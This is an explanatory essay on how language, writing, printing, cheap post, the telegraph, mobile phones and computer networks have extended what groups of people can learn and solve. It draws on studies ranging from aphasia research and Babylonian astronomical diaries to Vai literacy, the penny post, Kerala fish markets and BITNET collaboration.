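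The figure of 10 is contested, as *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) notes. According to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025), the neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times that the findings for conscious tasks were "airtight", but that including unconscious processes such as walking could give much higher rates. The calculations also count only information that matters for the task, so they leave out the tone of voice in which someone gives directions. But conscious processing is what matters for passing on explicit knowledge, and an estimate within a factor of two or three is good enough for that purpose.

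Suppose a textbook has 300,000 words. Reading it aloud at 160 words a minute would take 1,875 minutes, or about 31 hours. At Zheng and Meister's 5 bits per word, the book contains 1.5 million bits, about 190 kilobytes, which at 13.3 bits per second also takes about 31 hours. Dividing 1.5 million bits by Coupé and colleagues' 39 bits per second would give less than 11 hours, but this mixes two ways of counting bits and implies a speaking rate of 468 words a minute.

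Thirty-one hours is about four working days, which seems short for learning what took centuries to find, and one speaker can address a hundred people at once. But listeners forget most of what they hear, and without writing the speaker must first memorize the whole book. Someone who listened to such books for two hours every day for 50 years would finish about 1,170. Even a person with a perfect memory could learn only a small part of what a large society knows, and the rest would have to stay in other people's heads.

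If Zheng and Meister are right, a faster connection between two people would not help much. Elon Musk says his company Neuralink is building brain implants because speaking and typing are too slow. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk would communicate through an implant at about 10 bits per second, and could just as well use a telephone. AI systems can exchange information much faster than people can.

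### Does language improve individual thought?

Many philosophers and psychologists have believed that language also makes each person a better thinker. If so, comparing a group with a lone individual understates how much language has helped, because the individual has already benefited from it.

The strongest evidence that people can think without language comes from aphasia, the loss of language through brain damage. Fedorenko and colleagues review cases of people who can no longer produce or understand sentences but can still do arithmetic and algebra, solve logic problems, work out what caused an event, and infer what someone else believes. Brain scans of healthy people also show that the areas that respond to speech, writing and signing stay largely inactive while people do mathematics or read computer code. Those areas do respond somewhat when people look at pictures of events and judge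 what is happening, but people with aphasia do that task normally, so it doesn't require the language areas.

Adults therefore don't need sentences for any kind of reasoning that researchers have tested. Whether they needed language to learn to reason is harder to settle, because people with aphasia usually had decades of language before their injury and may have kept concepts they first learned through words. Fedorenko and colleagues cite evidence from deaf children who spent years with little or no language because their hearing parents didn't know a sign language. These children can still learn mathematics and reason about causes, though they develop some kinds of reasoning more slowly. Fedorenko and colleagues attribute the delay to missing information, since children learn most of what they know about the world from what others tell them.

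The Pirahã, a people of the Brazilian Amazon, have no words for exact numbers. Michael Frank, Daniel Everett and colleagues reported in 2008 that Pirahã adults could match a row of objects exactly while they could see it, but made mistakes when they had to remember how many there were. Without number words, they could tell that two sets were equal but had no reliable way to keep an exact quantity in mind. The Pirahã also have no custom of counting, so the experiment can't separate the effect of lacking number words from that of lacking practice.

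Fedorenko and Gibson co-authored that study, and their later argument is consistent with its result. They accept that the word "nine" lets people represent nine objects compactly, but point out that the numeral 9 does too, and that arithmetic doesn't engage the brain's language areas. This is a good reason to think people don't calculate in English or Portuguese. But the difference between words and numerals matters little for a group's problem-solving, because people learn both from others.

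Deaf children in Nicaragua created a new sign language after schools brought them together in the late 1970s, and each new group of children made it richer. Jennie Pyers and colleagues hid an object in a room, turned blindfolded signers around until they lost their bearings, and asked them to find it. Those who had learned the later version of the language did better than older signers who had learned the early one. Pyers and Ann Senghas also tested whether signers understood that a person can hold a false belief, for instance about where a toy is after someone has moved it. Adults who had learned the early version had few signs for thinking and knowing, and tended to fail the test. Over the next two years, those whose language developed also got better at understanding false beliefs.

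This improvement is better evidence than the comparison between age groups, because the same people changed. But people who talk more about thoughts also learn more about how other people think, so the signers may have gained information rather than a new mental ability. People with severe aphasia can pass false-belief tests, which suggests that language helps people learn to understand false beliefs but isn't needed to use that understanding.

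Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2026), in *How Important Is Language for Human-Like Intelligence?*, suggest that language may be a key ingredient in making a system intelligent, rather than something a sufficiently intelligent system learns to use. Watumull goes further in *Language Is a "Quite Useless" Tool*, a reply to Fedorenko and colleagues, arguing that language creates thoughts, mainly for communicating with oneself. But Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, conclude that people don't reason in a natural language. Fedorenko and Piantadosi co-wrote that paper, so it doesn't independently confirm the position Watumull was replying to.

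Part of the dispute is about what language is for. The linguist Noam Chomsky has long argued that language must serve thought, because ambiguous words would be a poor design for communication. Fedorenko and colleagues reply that listeners can usually tell the intended meaning from context, so ambiguity lets people reuse short, easy words. Thoughts don't seem ambiguous to the person having them. Their reply is convincing, but a tool for communication can still help people think. The evidence favours Fedorenko and colleagues on reasoning itself, but it favours their opponents on some of the concepts that people reason with.

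### When language began

Miyagawa and colleagues estimate that the capacity for language is at least about 135,000 years old. They base this on the earliest known split in the human population, between the ancestors of the Khoisan peoples of southern Africa and those of everyone else. Descendants on both sides have languages with similar structures. If the capacity for language had evolved after the split, some people today would probably lack it or communicate in a very different way.

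The date of the split is uncertain. Miyagawa and colleagues took a median from 15 genetic studies, whose lower estimates ranged from 53,000 to 178,000 years ago and whose upper estimates ranged from 110,000 to 210,000. The argument is also weaker if the two populations kept mixing after they began to separate, since a useful new ability could then have spread from one to the other.

Language may be much older than this minimum. Dediu and Levinson (2013), in *On the antiquity of language*, argue that Neanderthals had something like modern speech, which would mean it began at least half a million years ago, before their ancestors separated from ours. But *No Country for Oldowan Men* cites a review that found little or no reliable fossil evidence about whether extinct species could speak.

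About 1.7 million years ago, toolmakers began to produce the more regularly shaped stone tools that archaeologists call Acheulean. Morgan and colleagues think this took at least some teaching and possibly a simple form of language. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* adds that later Acheulean tools take more complex sequences of actions to make, and that making Acheulean tools activates brain regions strongly linked to language. The brain evidence is weak because language areas lie right beside areas that do other things, as Fedorenko and colleagues show.

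Miyagawa and colleagues believe that language triggered a change in behaviour. From about 100,000 years ago, people regularly used pigments, wore shell ornaments and engraved patterns, which earlier humans had done only occasionally. Other archaeologists think that modern behaviour built up gradually. Miyagawa and colleagues suggest that both views could be right if language sped up changes already under way. But their own dates put the capacity for language at least 35,000 years before these habits became routine, which is a long delay for a trigger. They discuss a proposal that people first used language only for private thought and began to speak later. In that case, language would have helped individuals first, and groups only once people started talking.

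The size of the jump depends heavily on whether language arose suddenly or gradually. Suppose language eventually made groups ten times better at some task, and a generation is 25 years. If the whole gain came within 1,000 years, each generation would have been about 6% better than the last. Spread over 35,000 years, the gain would be about 0.16% per generation, and over 500,000 years about 0.01%. Only the fastest case would clearly be a discontinuity, a jump much larger than the previous trend would have predicted. In the other two cases, groups would have ended up just as capable, but nobody alive at the time could have noticed the change.

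## What writing and printing added

Listeners have to remember what they hear, but a reader can reread a difficult page and compare it with a page from another book, even if both authors died centuries ago. Clay tablets or paper can also store ten thousand numbers that nobody would memorize.

The chance to compare accounts from different times is probably the least obvious of these benefits. People who hear two versions of a story decades apart seldom notice a contradiction, because their memory of the old version has faded or changed to suit the present. *The Consequences of Literacy* (1963), by the anthropologist Jack Goody and the literary scholar Ian Watt, gives an example from the Gonja state, in what is now northern Ghana. Around 1900, British officials wrote down the Gonja founding story, in which the founder had seven sons who each ruled one of the state's seven divisions. Sixty years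 later two divisions had disappeared, and storytellers gave the founder five sons. The storytellers may have been sincere, and only the officials' notes showed that the story had changed.

### From clay counters to accounts

The archaeologist Denise Schmandt-Besserat proposed that writing grew out of bookkeeping. Most Western scholars since Diderot in 1755 had believed that it grew out of pictures, according to Utah State University's *The Origins and Invention of Writing*.

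From about 7500 BC, people between Jordan and Iran kept count with small clay shapes called tokens. *Tokens and Writing* explains that cones, spheres and discs stood for measures of grain, and a tetrahedron for a unit of labour. By about 3300 BC, more elaborate tokens stood for one sheep, one jar of oil or one garment. Schmandt-Besserat (1986) describes in *Tokens* how she counted, sketched and measured the tokens in museums across North America, Europe and the Middle East.

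An official who wanted to record five sheep needed five sheep tokens. On Schmandt-Besserat's account, officials began to seal these sets inside hollow clay balls to prevent tampering. They pressed the tokens into the outside of the ball so that they could check the contents without breaking it. The marks made the tokens inside unnecessary, and a flat tablet with the same marks could replace the ball. Finally, scribes separated the number from the thing counted, using one sign for five and another for sheep, so that the sign for five could also be used for jars and garments. Science News quotes Schmandt-Besserat's conclusion that "writing emerged from counting".

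Denise Schmandt-Besserat's thesis about tokens has held up better for numbers than for words. An encyclopedia entry, *Denise Schmandt Besserat*, quotes the Assyriologist Robert Englund's 1998 finding that specialists generally accepted plain tokens as the forerunners of the earliest number signs. Her claims about the elaborate tokens have drawn much more criticism. Tokens varied widely across a huge area and thousands of years, so it is hard to believe they formed a single code. The first script also appeared quickly, during a political upheaval, and worked differently from anything before it.

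With one possible exception, tablets in that script, proto-cuneiform, are either administrative records or lists of words. The script did not record speech. In its earlier phase, from which Maiocchi (2025) counts 1,790 tablets, all from Uruk, the signs hardly ever represent sounds. A reader could have spoken the contents aloud in any language, as people can with "5 + 3 = 8". The first scribes were therefore using writing to keep track of many small facts, which is hard to do by talking.

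A few of these tablets lay beneath a collapsed roof whose timbers help date them to about 3250 BC. Egyptian scribes were marking small bone and ivory tags at about the same time. Specialists still disagree about who wrote first, and Maiocchi notes that they tend to favour the region they study.

### The Babylonian diaries

Some three thousand years after the accountants of Uruk, astronomers at the Esagil temple in Babylon kept what historians call the Astronomical Diaries, recording the positions of the moon and planets, the level of the Euphrates, the prices of goods and the news of the city. Ossendrijver (2018), in *Keeping the Watch*, counts about 1,000 diaries spanning almost six centuries, from 652 to 60 BC. Only a few are older than 400 BC, and the first in the standard form dates from 568 BC, according to BMCR's *Keeping Watch in Babylon* (2020).

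The astronomers used the diaries to predict the planets by what historians call the Goal-Year method. A planet repeats nearly the same motions on nearly the same calendar dates after a fixed period of years. To predict its motions for the coming year, an astronomer only had to find the diary from one period before that year and copy out what the planet did then. *A Study of Babylonian Goal-Year Planetary Astronomy* (Gray, 2009) lists the periods. The last column of the table shows which old records a forecast for 200 BC would have needed.

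| Planet | Period in years | Records needed for 200 BC |
|---|---|---|
| Venus | 8 | 208 BC |
| Mercury | 46 | 246 BC |
| Saturn | 59 | 259 BC |
| Jupiter | 71 for appearances and turning points, 83 for passing stars | 271 and 283 BC |
| Mars | 79 for appearances and turning points, 47 for passing stars | 279 and 247 BC |

The dates need a small correction. Venus repeats its cycle of appearances every 583.9 days, so five cycles take 2,919.6 days. Eight Babylonian years usually contained 99 lunar months of 29.53 days, or 2,923.5 days. Venus therefore returns about four days earlier in the calendar, and three of the tablets in Gray's survey record that correction.

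Mars is a much better example of what the archive made possible than Venus, whose period repeats several times in a lifetime and could have been discovered by one patient person. Tablets mention several periods for Mars, including 15, 32 and 47 years, but when Gray tested them against modern calculations of the planet's appearances and turning points, only those of 79 and 284 years worked reasonably well. Someone who started watching at 15 would have been 94 when Mars completed the 79-year period.

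Astronomers could guess a period without waiting that long by combining shorter ones. Gray shows how this might have worked for Mercury. A tablet lists one period of 46 years less one day and another of 13 years less three days. Three of the first minus one of the second makes 3 × 46 − 13 = 125 years, and the corrections cancel, since 3 × (−1) − (−3) = 0. The same tablet lists a period of exactly 125 years. An astronomer could likewise have added 32 and 47 to get 79 for Mars, but only someone with 79 years of records could check that the sum worked better than its parts. One tablet lists a period of 6,400 years for Venus, which somebody must have calculated, since that is about eight times as long as the whole tradition lasted.

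The astronomers also arranged their records to make patterns easier to see. One tablet sets out observations of Jupiter in columns at 12-year intervals. *Babylonian Astro-Historiography of the Late First Millennium BCE* (Ossendrijver and Waerzeggers, 2025) explains that when clouds hid an event, the diarist entered a predicted date and marked it "not observed". Without these entries, a cloudy night would have left a gap in the forecast decades later. The scribe on duty did not need to understand how a successor would use the record.

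Babylonian astronomers at first looked up their predictions in the archive. After the fourth century BC, they developed mathematical methods that could generate a long series of predictions from one starting date and position. These methods still depended on the archive, because they used longer and more accurate periods derived from old records.

The same archive also encouraged some bad science. Good records let people test ideas, but they also contain more coincidences that people can mistake for real connections. The diaries recorded prices and river levels alongside observations of the planets, so scholars looked for links between them. One tablet gives planetary periods for calculating rain and floods. BMCR describes rules for predicting market prices from the sky and comments that astronomical methods need not work in economics.

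Few people had a chance to spot the mistakes, either. The astronomers preserved their work very well, but they still wrote in Akkadian and Sumerian signs after Aramaic had replaced Akkadian in everyday speech, and they treated their methods as secret.

### Written numbers as tools

The Babylonians wrote numbers in a place-value system, in which a digit's value depends on its position. Their base, 60, survives in our minutes and seconds. Roman numerals don't use place value, which makes them harder to multiply.

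In modern numerals, 27 × 14 is 27 × 4 plus 27 × 10, or 108 + 270 = 378. In Roman numerals the problem is XXVII × XIIII, with 14 written as XIIII instead of XIV. Multiplying by X turns every X into C, every V into L and every I into X, so XXVII becomes CCLXX. Multiplying by IIII means writing XXVII four times, which gives eight Xs, four Vs and eight Is. The four Vs make two more Xs, the ten Xs make C, and five of the Is make V, so the result is CVIII. Adding CCLXX and CVIII gives CCCLXXVIII, or 378.

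This is clumsy but possible, and Romans usually avoided it by calculating on a counting board and writing down only the result. The stronger argument for place value is that it works at any size. A child who knows the 36 products from 2 × 2 to 9 × 9 can multiply numbers of any length. The working for 2,700 × 1,400 is the same as before, with four zeros added at the end. Writing the answer, 3,780,000, in Roman numerals requires new symbols. Written working also leaves each step on the page for someone else to check, whereas each move on a counting board erases the one before.

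Better numerals only make calculation faster, but a table of planetary positions may take thousands of calculations. An astronomer who does each one ten times as fast may finish a table that would otherwise take several lifetimes.

### Did literacy change reasoning itself?

Some scholars have made the bolder claim that reading and writing changed how people think. Goody and Watt argued that the Greek alphabet made literacy common enough for people to compare written accounts, doubt their traditions and develop formal logic. The classicist Eric Havelock argued in *Preface to Plato* (1963) that once Greeks no longer had to keep their knowledge in memorable verse, they could think about justice in general as well as the deeds of just men. Walter Ong went further in *Orality and Literacy* (1982), claiming that writing restructures consciousness.

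Ong relied partly on interviews that the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria conducted in Uzbekistan in the early 1930s. Luria told villagers that all bears in the snowy far north are white, and that Novaya Zemlya is in the far north. When he asked what colour the bears there were, some villagers who could not read said that they had never been there and couldn't say. Those with a little education usually answered white. But they had been to school as well as learned to read, so literacy alone may not explain the difference. Refusing to guess about a place one has never seen is also not obviously bad reasoning.

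In Senegal, Patricia Greenfield asked Wolof children to sort pictures and objects into groups and explain their choices. Schoolchildren switched more easily between sorting by colour, shape and use, and gave fuller reasons. But the children who could read were also the ones who went to school, so this study, too, could not separate the effects of literacy from those of schooling.

Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole studied the Vai, a people of north-western Liberia, where men learned to read and write without schools or professional teachers. The Vai have their own script, with a character for each syllable. In *Literacy without Schooling*, Scribner and Cole (1978) report that 20 to 25% of Vai men could read and write it. The men used it for letters, business ledgers and lists of who had given what at a funeral. According to Spinuzzi (2018), in *Reading :: The Psychology of Literacy*, Scribner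 and Cole had Luria's expedition in mind when they planned their research.

Scribner and Cole first tested more than 700 adults on tasks that included sorting and verbal reasoning. People with more schooling did better, but those who knew only the Vai script did no better than those who couldn't read at all. They then tested whether literacy helps people analyse language, for instance by defining words or explaining what is wrong with an ungrammatical sentence. Readers of Vai did slightly better on a few of these tasks. But people who did well on one were hardly more likely to do well on another, so there was no sign of a general skill.

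Scribner and Cole had more success when they watched how Vai readers used the script and based their tests on those uses. The most common use was writing letters, so the researchers taught people a simple board game and asked them to explain it, first to someone who had never seen it and then in a dictated letter. Men who knew the script gave much more information, both in the letter and face to face. They also usually started by saying what kind of game it was, much as a Vai letter opens with its purpose.

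The other test was based on what makes Vai hard to read. The script leaves out tone, which distinguishes many words, and puts no spaces between them. Readers therefore repeat the syllables in different ways until they make sense. Scribner and Cole played recordings of sentences broken into either words or syllables. Experienced readers understood the sentences broken into syllables better than everyone else did, but had no advantage with those broken into words.

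Scribner and Cole did not choose at random who learned the script, so perhaps men who were already good at explaining things were more likely to learn it. That could explain the board game results. It explains the listening test results less well, because a general talent should have helped with words too.

This is strong evidence against the idea that learning to read gives a person new powers of abstract reasoning. Even on the tasks where readers did best, some people who couldn't read scored highly. But it hardly tests Goody's claim about what happened as people compared texts over centuries, because the Vai had used their script for only about 150 years, mostly for practical purposes. Scribner and Cole also warn against confusing the history of ideas with the development of one mind. A Babylonian astronomer needed the tablets to find the period of Mars, but he didn't need a new kind of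 intelligence.

### Societies that managed without writing

The Inca ruled perhaps ten million people without writing, as the word is normally understood. Their officials kept records on sets of knotted cords called khipu, which used place value. The type of knot and its position on the cord showed ones, tens, hundreds and so on. Researchers can read the numbers on many khipu but still don't know whether some also recorded words. The Inca are therefore good evidence that an empire can do without writing if it has another way to keep records.

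Indian priests preserved the Rigveda, a collection of more than a thousand hymns, by memory for some three thousand years. To build in redundancy, students learn the words in patterns as well as in order. If the words are A, B and C, one pattern runs AB, BA, AB, then BC, CB, BC. A student who drops or changes a word breaks the pattern in several places and is likely to notice. Goody doubted that anyone could achieve such accuracy without a written text to check against, but this method shows how they might have. However, it takes years of training and suits a text that must never change.

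Pacific navigators found islands across thousands of kilometres of ocean using the stars, the swell and the flight of birds. In 1976 Mau Piailug, from the Micronesian island of Satawal, guided the canoe Hōkūleʻa from Hawaii to Tahiti without instruments. The Hawaiians had asked him because nobody in Hawaii still knew how. Their ancestors' skill had disappeared when it stopped being passed from teacher to student, as Henrich's model of cultural loss would predict. Written sailing directions might not have saved it, because much of a navigator's knowledge comes from practice.

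Memory can therefore preserve a sacred text or a skill in constant use, but it works poorly for facts whose value nobody yet knows. No one would memorise where Mars was on one spring evening in case somebody needed it 79 years later. A tablet recorded that observation, and a khipu could have done so too.

### Did growing states need better records?

If Uruk's officials needed writing because the city had outgrown their memories, other growing states should have struggled without better records. Shin, Price and colleagues (2020), in *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution*, looked for signs of this in Seshat, a database of what historians and archaeologists know about past societies. They used data on 285 polities, from villages to empires, in 30 regions. Earlier researchers had combined 51 variables into nine, including population, territory, writing, kinds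 of text and money.

Shin and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of variables that capture the most variation between cases. The first combination gives all nine variables similar positive weights, so it works as an overall score for complexity. It captures 77% of the variation, while the second captures only 6%. The second gives positive weights to writing (+0.31), money (+0.28) and texts (+0.24) and negative weights to territory (−0.35), the capital's population (−0.27) and total population (−0.25), so a society that scores high on it has a lot of record-keeping for its size.

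As overall complexity rises, the average second score falls, then rises, then falls again. This means that societies first mainly grew, then mainly improved their records and money, and then mainly grew again. Shin and colleagues call the first turning point the Scale Threshold and the second the Information Threshold. They suggest that states reach a point where they can't easily grow further until they process information better, and that some collapses without an obvious outside cause may have happened to states that never made this improvement.

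The Inca fit this poorly. They were the only society in the sample from the Americas to pass the Information Threshold, yet they had one of the sample's lowest scores for record-keeping relative to size. One could argue that khipu served the same purpose as writing and that the database scores them too low, but then the scores don't measure what the theory is about. The sample also leaves out the Aztecs and the Maya, who had a full writing system.

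The thresholds are also uncertain, since Shin and colleagues located them by looking at graphs, in a database that they call quite small. The scoring system may itself have created the second threshold, because a state that already has the highest possible mark for writing can gain only in size, whether or not writing made the growth possible. Shin and colleagues acknowledge that such a ceiling could explain why the largest states in the data look so alike.

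Missing evidence is an even bigger problem. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)* (Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos, 2026) describes a 2019 study in *Nature* that used Seshat to argue that complex societies came before belief in moralising gods. Critics showed that most of the relevant data were missing and that the researchers had treated the gaps as evidence that such beliefs were absent. When the critics used only the observed data, the result reversed, and the study was withdrawn in 2021. Shin and colleagues used a better method, which fills each gap with several plausible values, but those values are still estimates. Their results make it plausible that large states need good records, but don't show how good the records must be or how large a state must be to need them.

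### Cheaper books and identical copies

Printing reduced the labour needed for each book because a printer does most of the work once, whereas a scribe repeats all of it for every copy. Suppose a scribe takes 60 days to copy a book, while a workshop spends 1,500 working days setting the type and printing 500 copies. Each printed copy then takes three days of labour instead of 60. Book prices fell less than that, partly because paper still cost money. Jeremiah Dittmar's *Information Technology and Economic Change* (2011) reports that they fell by about two-thirds between 1450 and 1500.

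The historian Elizabeth Eisenstein argued in *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979) that the uniformity of printed copies mattered as well as their price. If scribes copying a table of 5,000 numbers each get one number in 500 wrong, the first copy has about ten errors. If each scribe works from the previous copy, the tenth has about 99, because 0.998¹⁰ is about 0.98. An equally careless typesetter also makes about ten errors, but every printed copy has the same ten. Any reader who finds one can tell the printer, who can correct it in the next edition. Scholars in different cities can also discuss line 12 of page 80 and know they are looking at the same text.

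In 1563 the sixteen-year-old Tycho Brahe watched Jupiter and Saturn pass close together and checked the date against the predictions in printed tables. The older tables, based on Ptolemy, were wrong by about a month, and the newer ones, based on Copernicus, by several days. Tycho decided that astronomy needed better observations and spent much of his life making them. A student a century earlier would have been lucky to find two good sets of tables, and could not have known whether the astronomer had made a mistake or a scribe had introduced it in copying.

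Eisenstein's critics reply that early printed books were much less reliable than she claimed. The historian Adrian Johns, in *The Nature of the Book* (1998), describes printers who pirated, altered and botched texts. They corrected pages during the print run, so copies of the same edition could differ, as copies of Shakespeare's First Folio do. Johns argues that readers learned to trust print because guilds, publishers and learned societies spent generations making it trustworthy.

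Johns is right that a press doesn't guarantee an accurate text. But Eisenstein was comparing print with handwriting, and even a bad edition gave hundreds of readers almost the same text, so many of them could object to the same errors. In 1631 the king's printers in London published a Bible that left the word "not" out of the commandment against adultery. The authorities fined them and tried to recall the edition. The same mistake in a single manuscript might have gone unnoticed for years.

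Dittmar tried to measure printing's effect on European cities by comparing those that acquired a press in the late 1400s with otherwise similar cities that did not. Between 1500 and 1600, the cities with a press grew 60% faster. For example, if a city without a press grew from 10,000 people to 13,000, a similar city with one would have grown to 14,800.

To check whether printers had simply chosen cities with good prospects, Dittmar looked at how the cities with presses had grown before they got them, and found no earlier advantage. His second test used distance from Mainz, where Gutenberg had worked. The first printers learned the craft there and kept it fairly secret, so presses tended to reach nearby cities sooner, whatever those cities' prospects. If presses caused growth, cities closer to Mainz should have grown faster after 1500 because they were more likely to have one. They did, and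 he found no significant effect of distance from Venice, Amsterdam, London or Wittenberg.

The method works only if being near Mainz didn't help cities in some other way. The result for Wittenberg makes it less likely that Dittmar was really measuring the spread of Luther's Reformation. Trade along the Rhine is harder to rule out. Cities also grew mostly by attracting people from elsewhere, so some of the gain to printing cities may have been a loss to others. Dittmar notes that economists had found no evidence of the press's effects in data on productivity or income per person.

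Population is also only a rough sign that people were solving more problems. But Dittmar's explanation does involve knowledge. Books were heavy and expensive to move, and cheap postage and scholarly journals were still far off, so people who lived near a printer had an advantage. They could buy manuals of commercial arithmetic, such as one printed at Treviso, near Venice, in 1478, which taught merchants to calculate prices, exchange rates and shares of profit with place-value numerals.

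## What post, telegraph and internet added

A reader in the 1500s could learn from an author in another country but had no cheap way to reply. Letters stayed expensive until governments cut postage in the nineteenth century, when engineers also began to lay telegraph cables. Computer networks later made long-distance messages almost free.

Faster communication can help a group by letting people act on fresher facts, work with more partners, and copy good ideas sooner. Fresher facts mostly increase speed, because people make the same kinds of decision with less delay. New partners can increase reach if each knows something the others don't. Copying lets more people do what one person has already worked out, but it increases the group's reach only if somebody builds on the idea.

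Problems with deadlines are one important exception. A late answer is useless, so speed can determine whether anyone solves them.

### A penny a letter

In the 1830s the British Post Office charged for letters by distance and number of sheets. A single sheet cost 4 pence for up to 15 miles and 10 pence for 120 to 170 miles. Sending three sheets from London to Edinburgh cost 39½ pence, between a tenth and a fifth of what a professor earned in a day. In January 1840 the government introduced a flat rate of one penny for a standard letter to anywhere in the country, and the same three sheets then cost 2 pence. People posted 73 million letters in 1839 and 151 million in 1840.

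The old rates rose with distance, so the reform helped distant correspondents more than near ones. Hanlon, Heblich and colleagues (2022), in *A Penny for Your Thoughts*, used this difference to test whether expensive postage had held back science. They took 389 articles published between 1830 and 1849 in the *Philosophical Transactions*, Britain's leading scientific journal, and worked out where the authors and the living scientists they cited had their homes.

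Before the reform, citations between two towns were roughly proportional to

(old postage)^−1.198

so a pair of towns with 10% higher postage had about 11% fewer citations. After the reform, the exponent shrank by 0.834, to −0.364, and the same 10% difference in the old rates went with only about 3% fewer citations. Since 0.834 is 70% of 1.198, the reform removed about 70% of the penalty. The rest probably reflects other disadvantages of distance.

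The result held when Hanlon and colleagues compared each pair of towns only with itself before and after 1840. Railways spread in the same decade and made distant towns easier to reach, so they may explain part of the change.

The evidence on inventions is weaker. Outside London, towns whose access to cheap letters improved by one standard deviation more than average produced 2.2 to 3.3% more patents, relative to the average before the reform. This estimate adjusts for population and transport and is significant only at the 10% level. Without the adjustments, it is smaller and not significant.

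Cheap post could extend a group's reach. The botanist John Henslow sent farmers in Suffolk 100 copies of printed instructions for an agricultural experiment. In 1843 he wrote to Rowland Hill, who had campaigned for the penny post, that he could never have kept up the resulting correspondence without the penny post. One farmer could have repeated the experiment for years but would have learned only about his own fields.

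### Cotton prices and the Atlantic cable

In the 1860s merchants bought American cotton in New York and shipped it to Liverpool to sell to British mills. News of Liverpool prices crossed the Atlantic by steamship. In October 1865, according to LSE Business Review's *The trade impact of the transatlantic telegraph* (2018), New York prices responded to a rise in British demand only when a ship arrived with the news.

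Suppose the news took ten days and the cotton took another ten. The extra cotton would reach Liverpool 20 days after demand rose, when the mills might no longer want it. If the news took one day, the cotton would arrive after 11 days.

The first lasting telegraph cable across the Atlantic opened on 28 July 1866. *Real Effects of Information Frictions* (Steinwender, 2018) compared daily cotton prices and shipments in the year before and the year after. The average age of the news fell from 10 working days to 1.3. The gap between the Liverpool and New York prices shrank by 35%, from 2.56 to 1.65 pence a pound, and its variance fell by 93%. Average daily exports rose from 460 bales to 632.

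The American Civil War had ended only three months before the study period began, so a recovering market might have become steadier even without the cable. But the cable's opening date depended largely on luck, since four earlier attempts had failed. Steinwender also found that prices diverged more when bad weather delayed the mail ships before 1866 and when the cable broke down afterwards, which a general recovery would not explain.

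She estimates that the cable's benefit equalled 8% of the value of the cotton exports. About three-quarters of this came from sending cotton at better times, and the rest from sending more of it. The cable let merchants trade faster and with fewer mistakes, but they already knew how to trade and didn't learn to solve a new kind of problem.

### Phones in the fish markets of Kerala

Fishermen in northern Kerala, in south-west India, had a similar problem with a much shorter deadline. Most beach markets opened at 5 a.m. and closed at 8, nobody could afford to store fish overnight, and a boat usually had time to visit only one market. Crews at sea couldn't find out prices on shore.

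On 14 January 1997, eleven boats at Badagara found no buyers and dumped their sardines. At two other markets within 15 kilometres, where prices were nearly 10 rupees a kilogram, 27 buyers were about to leave without fish. Jensen (2007), in *The Digital Provide*, calculates that an average boat at Badagara lost as much as 3,400 rupees in profit, although the fuel to reach another market would have cost only about 205 rupees.

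Mobile phone service reached one region of the coast in January 1997, a second in July 1998 and a third in May 2000, with signals that extended more than 20 kilometres out to sea. Jensen surveyed 300 fishing crews every week from 1996 to 2001. The table shows how much prices differed between the markets in each region on the same morning, measured as the standard deviation divided by the average price.

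| Region | No phones | Phones in region I | Phones in regions I and II | Phones in all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 68% | 14% | 8% | 7% |
| II | 62% | 55% | 12% | 8% |
| III | 69% | 57% | 54% | 14% |

In each region, prices converged when phones arrived and hardly changed before that. The share of crews who couldn't sell their catch fell from 5–8% to zero. Fishermen's profits rose by 8% on average, and consumers paid 4% less. A national policy or better boats probably don't explain this pattern, because they would have had to reach the three regions on the same schedule as the phones.

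How widely the result applies is much less certain. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Whatever happened to the price of fish?* asks how representative Jensen's findings are, and other critics dispute his methods. Jensen points out that better information won't help a fisherman who must sell to the buyer he owes money to. The fishermen he surveyed said they had no such obligations, but fishermen elsewhere often do.

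The phone example also shows why deadlines matter. A crew with unlimited time could have visited every market and chosen the best, but with three hours and a cargo of sardines, it could find the best market only by calling ahead.

### Universities join a network

BITNET, an early computer network for universities, began in 1981 with a link between the City University of New York and Yale. Academics used it for email, mailing lists and sending files. In *Restructuring Research* (2006), Agrawal and Goldfarb studied 270 American universities that published in seven leading electrical engineering journals between 1981 and 1991.

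After both universities in a pair had joined BITNET, their researchers were about 40% more likely to publish together in a given year. When only one had joined, there was no significant increase. Collaboration also did not rise in the years before both joined, as it might have if universities had joined because they were already working together more. The absolute increase was small, because an average pair had only about a 1 in 750 chance of publishing together in any year.

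The likelihood rose by 133% for pairs of one top-ranked and one middle-ranked university. Agrawal and Goldfarb suggest that researchers at the top universities could now send data to colleagues elsewhere for analysis, which is a division of cognitive labour. Surprisingly, such pairs gained most when they were close together, such as MIT and Northeastern University in the Boston area. Perhaps people who could easily meet had more ideas to discuss by email.

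This study can't show whether engineers solved more problems in total, because the seven journals published roughly the same number of papers throughout. Patent numbers aren't limited in this way, and *ICT, Collaboration, and Innovation* (Wernsdorf, Nagler and Watzinger, 2022) used them to compare areas around universities that had joined BITNET with areas whose universities joined later. Joining added about 0.3 university patents a year per 100,000 local people. Most of the increase came from inventors who had not worked together before, and all of it came from universities outside cities, where suitable partners were presumably harder to find. Company inventors, who had no access to BITNET, did not file more patents.

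But the average university patent received fewer citations after BITNET arrived, and the new patents resembled existing ones more closely. The network clearly helped people find partners and produce more inventions, but it is less clear that the new teams invented things earlier teams could not have.

### Scientists cut off by war

The First World War made it harder for scientists to share their work across borders. Before the war, a leading German chemistry journal reached Harvard's library about 26 days after publication. By 1917 it took about 500 days. After the war, scientists from the Allied countries kept Germans and Austrians out of most international conferences, and the boycott officially ended only in 1926.

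Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, found that the share of citations going to recent research from the enemy side fell by about 85%. Scientists mostly seem not to have known about this newer work. Hostility alone can't explain the drop, because they went on citing the enemy's prewar work about as much as before.

Iaria and colleagues measured the damage by comparing scientists who had relied on the best foreign research with those who had relied on research from home. American biochemists had depended heavily on work from the enemy side, while American biologists had not. After 1914, the biochemists' output fell by about 30% relative to the biologists'. Scientists cut off from the best research also produced less work that led to a Nobel Prize nomination. The results were similar when the comparison left out chemists, many of whom had worked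 on weapons, and when it allowed for the war's different effects on each field and each side.

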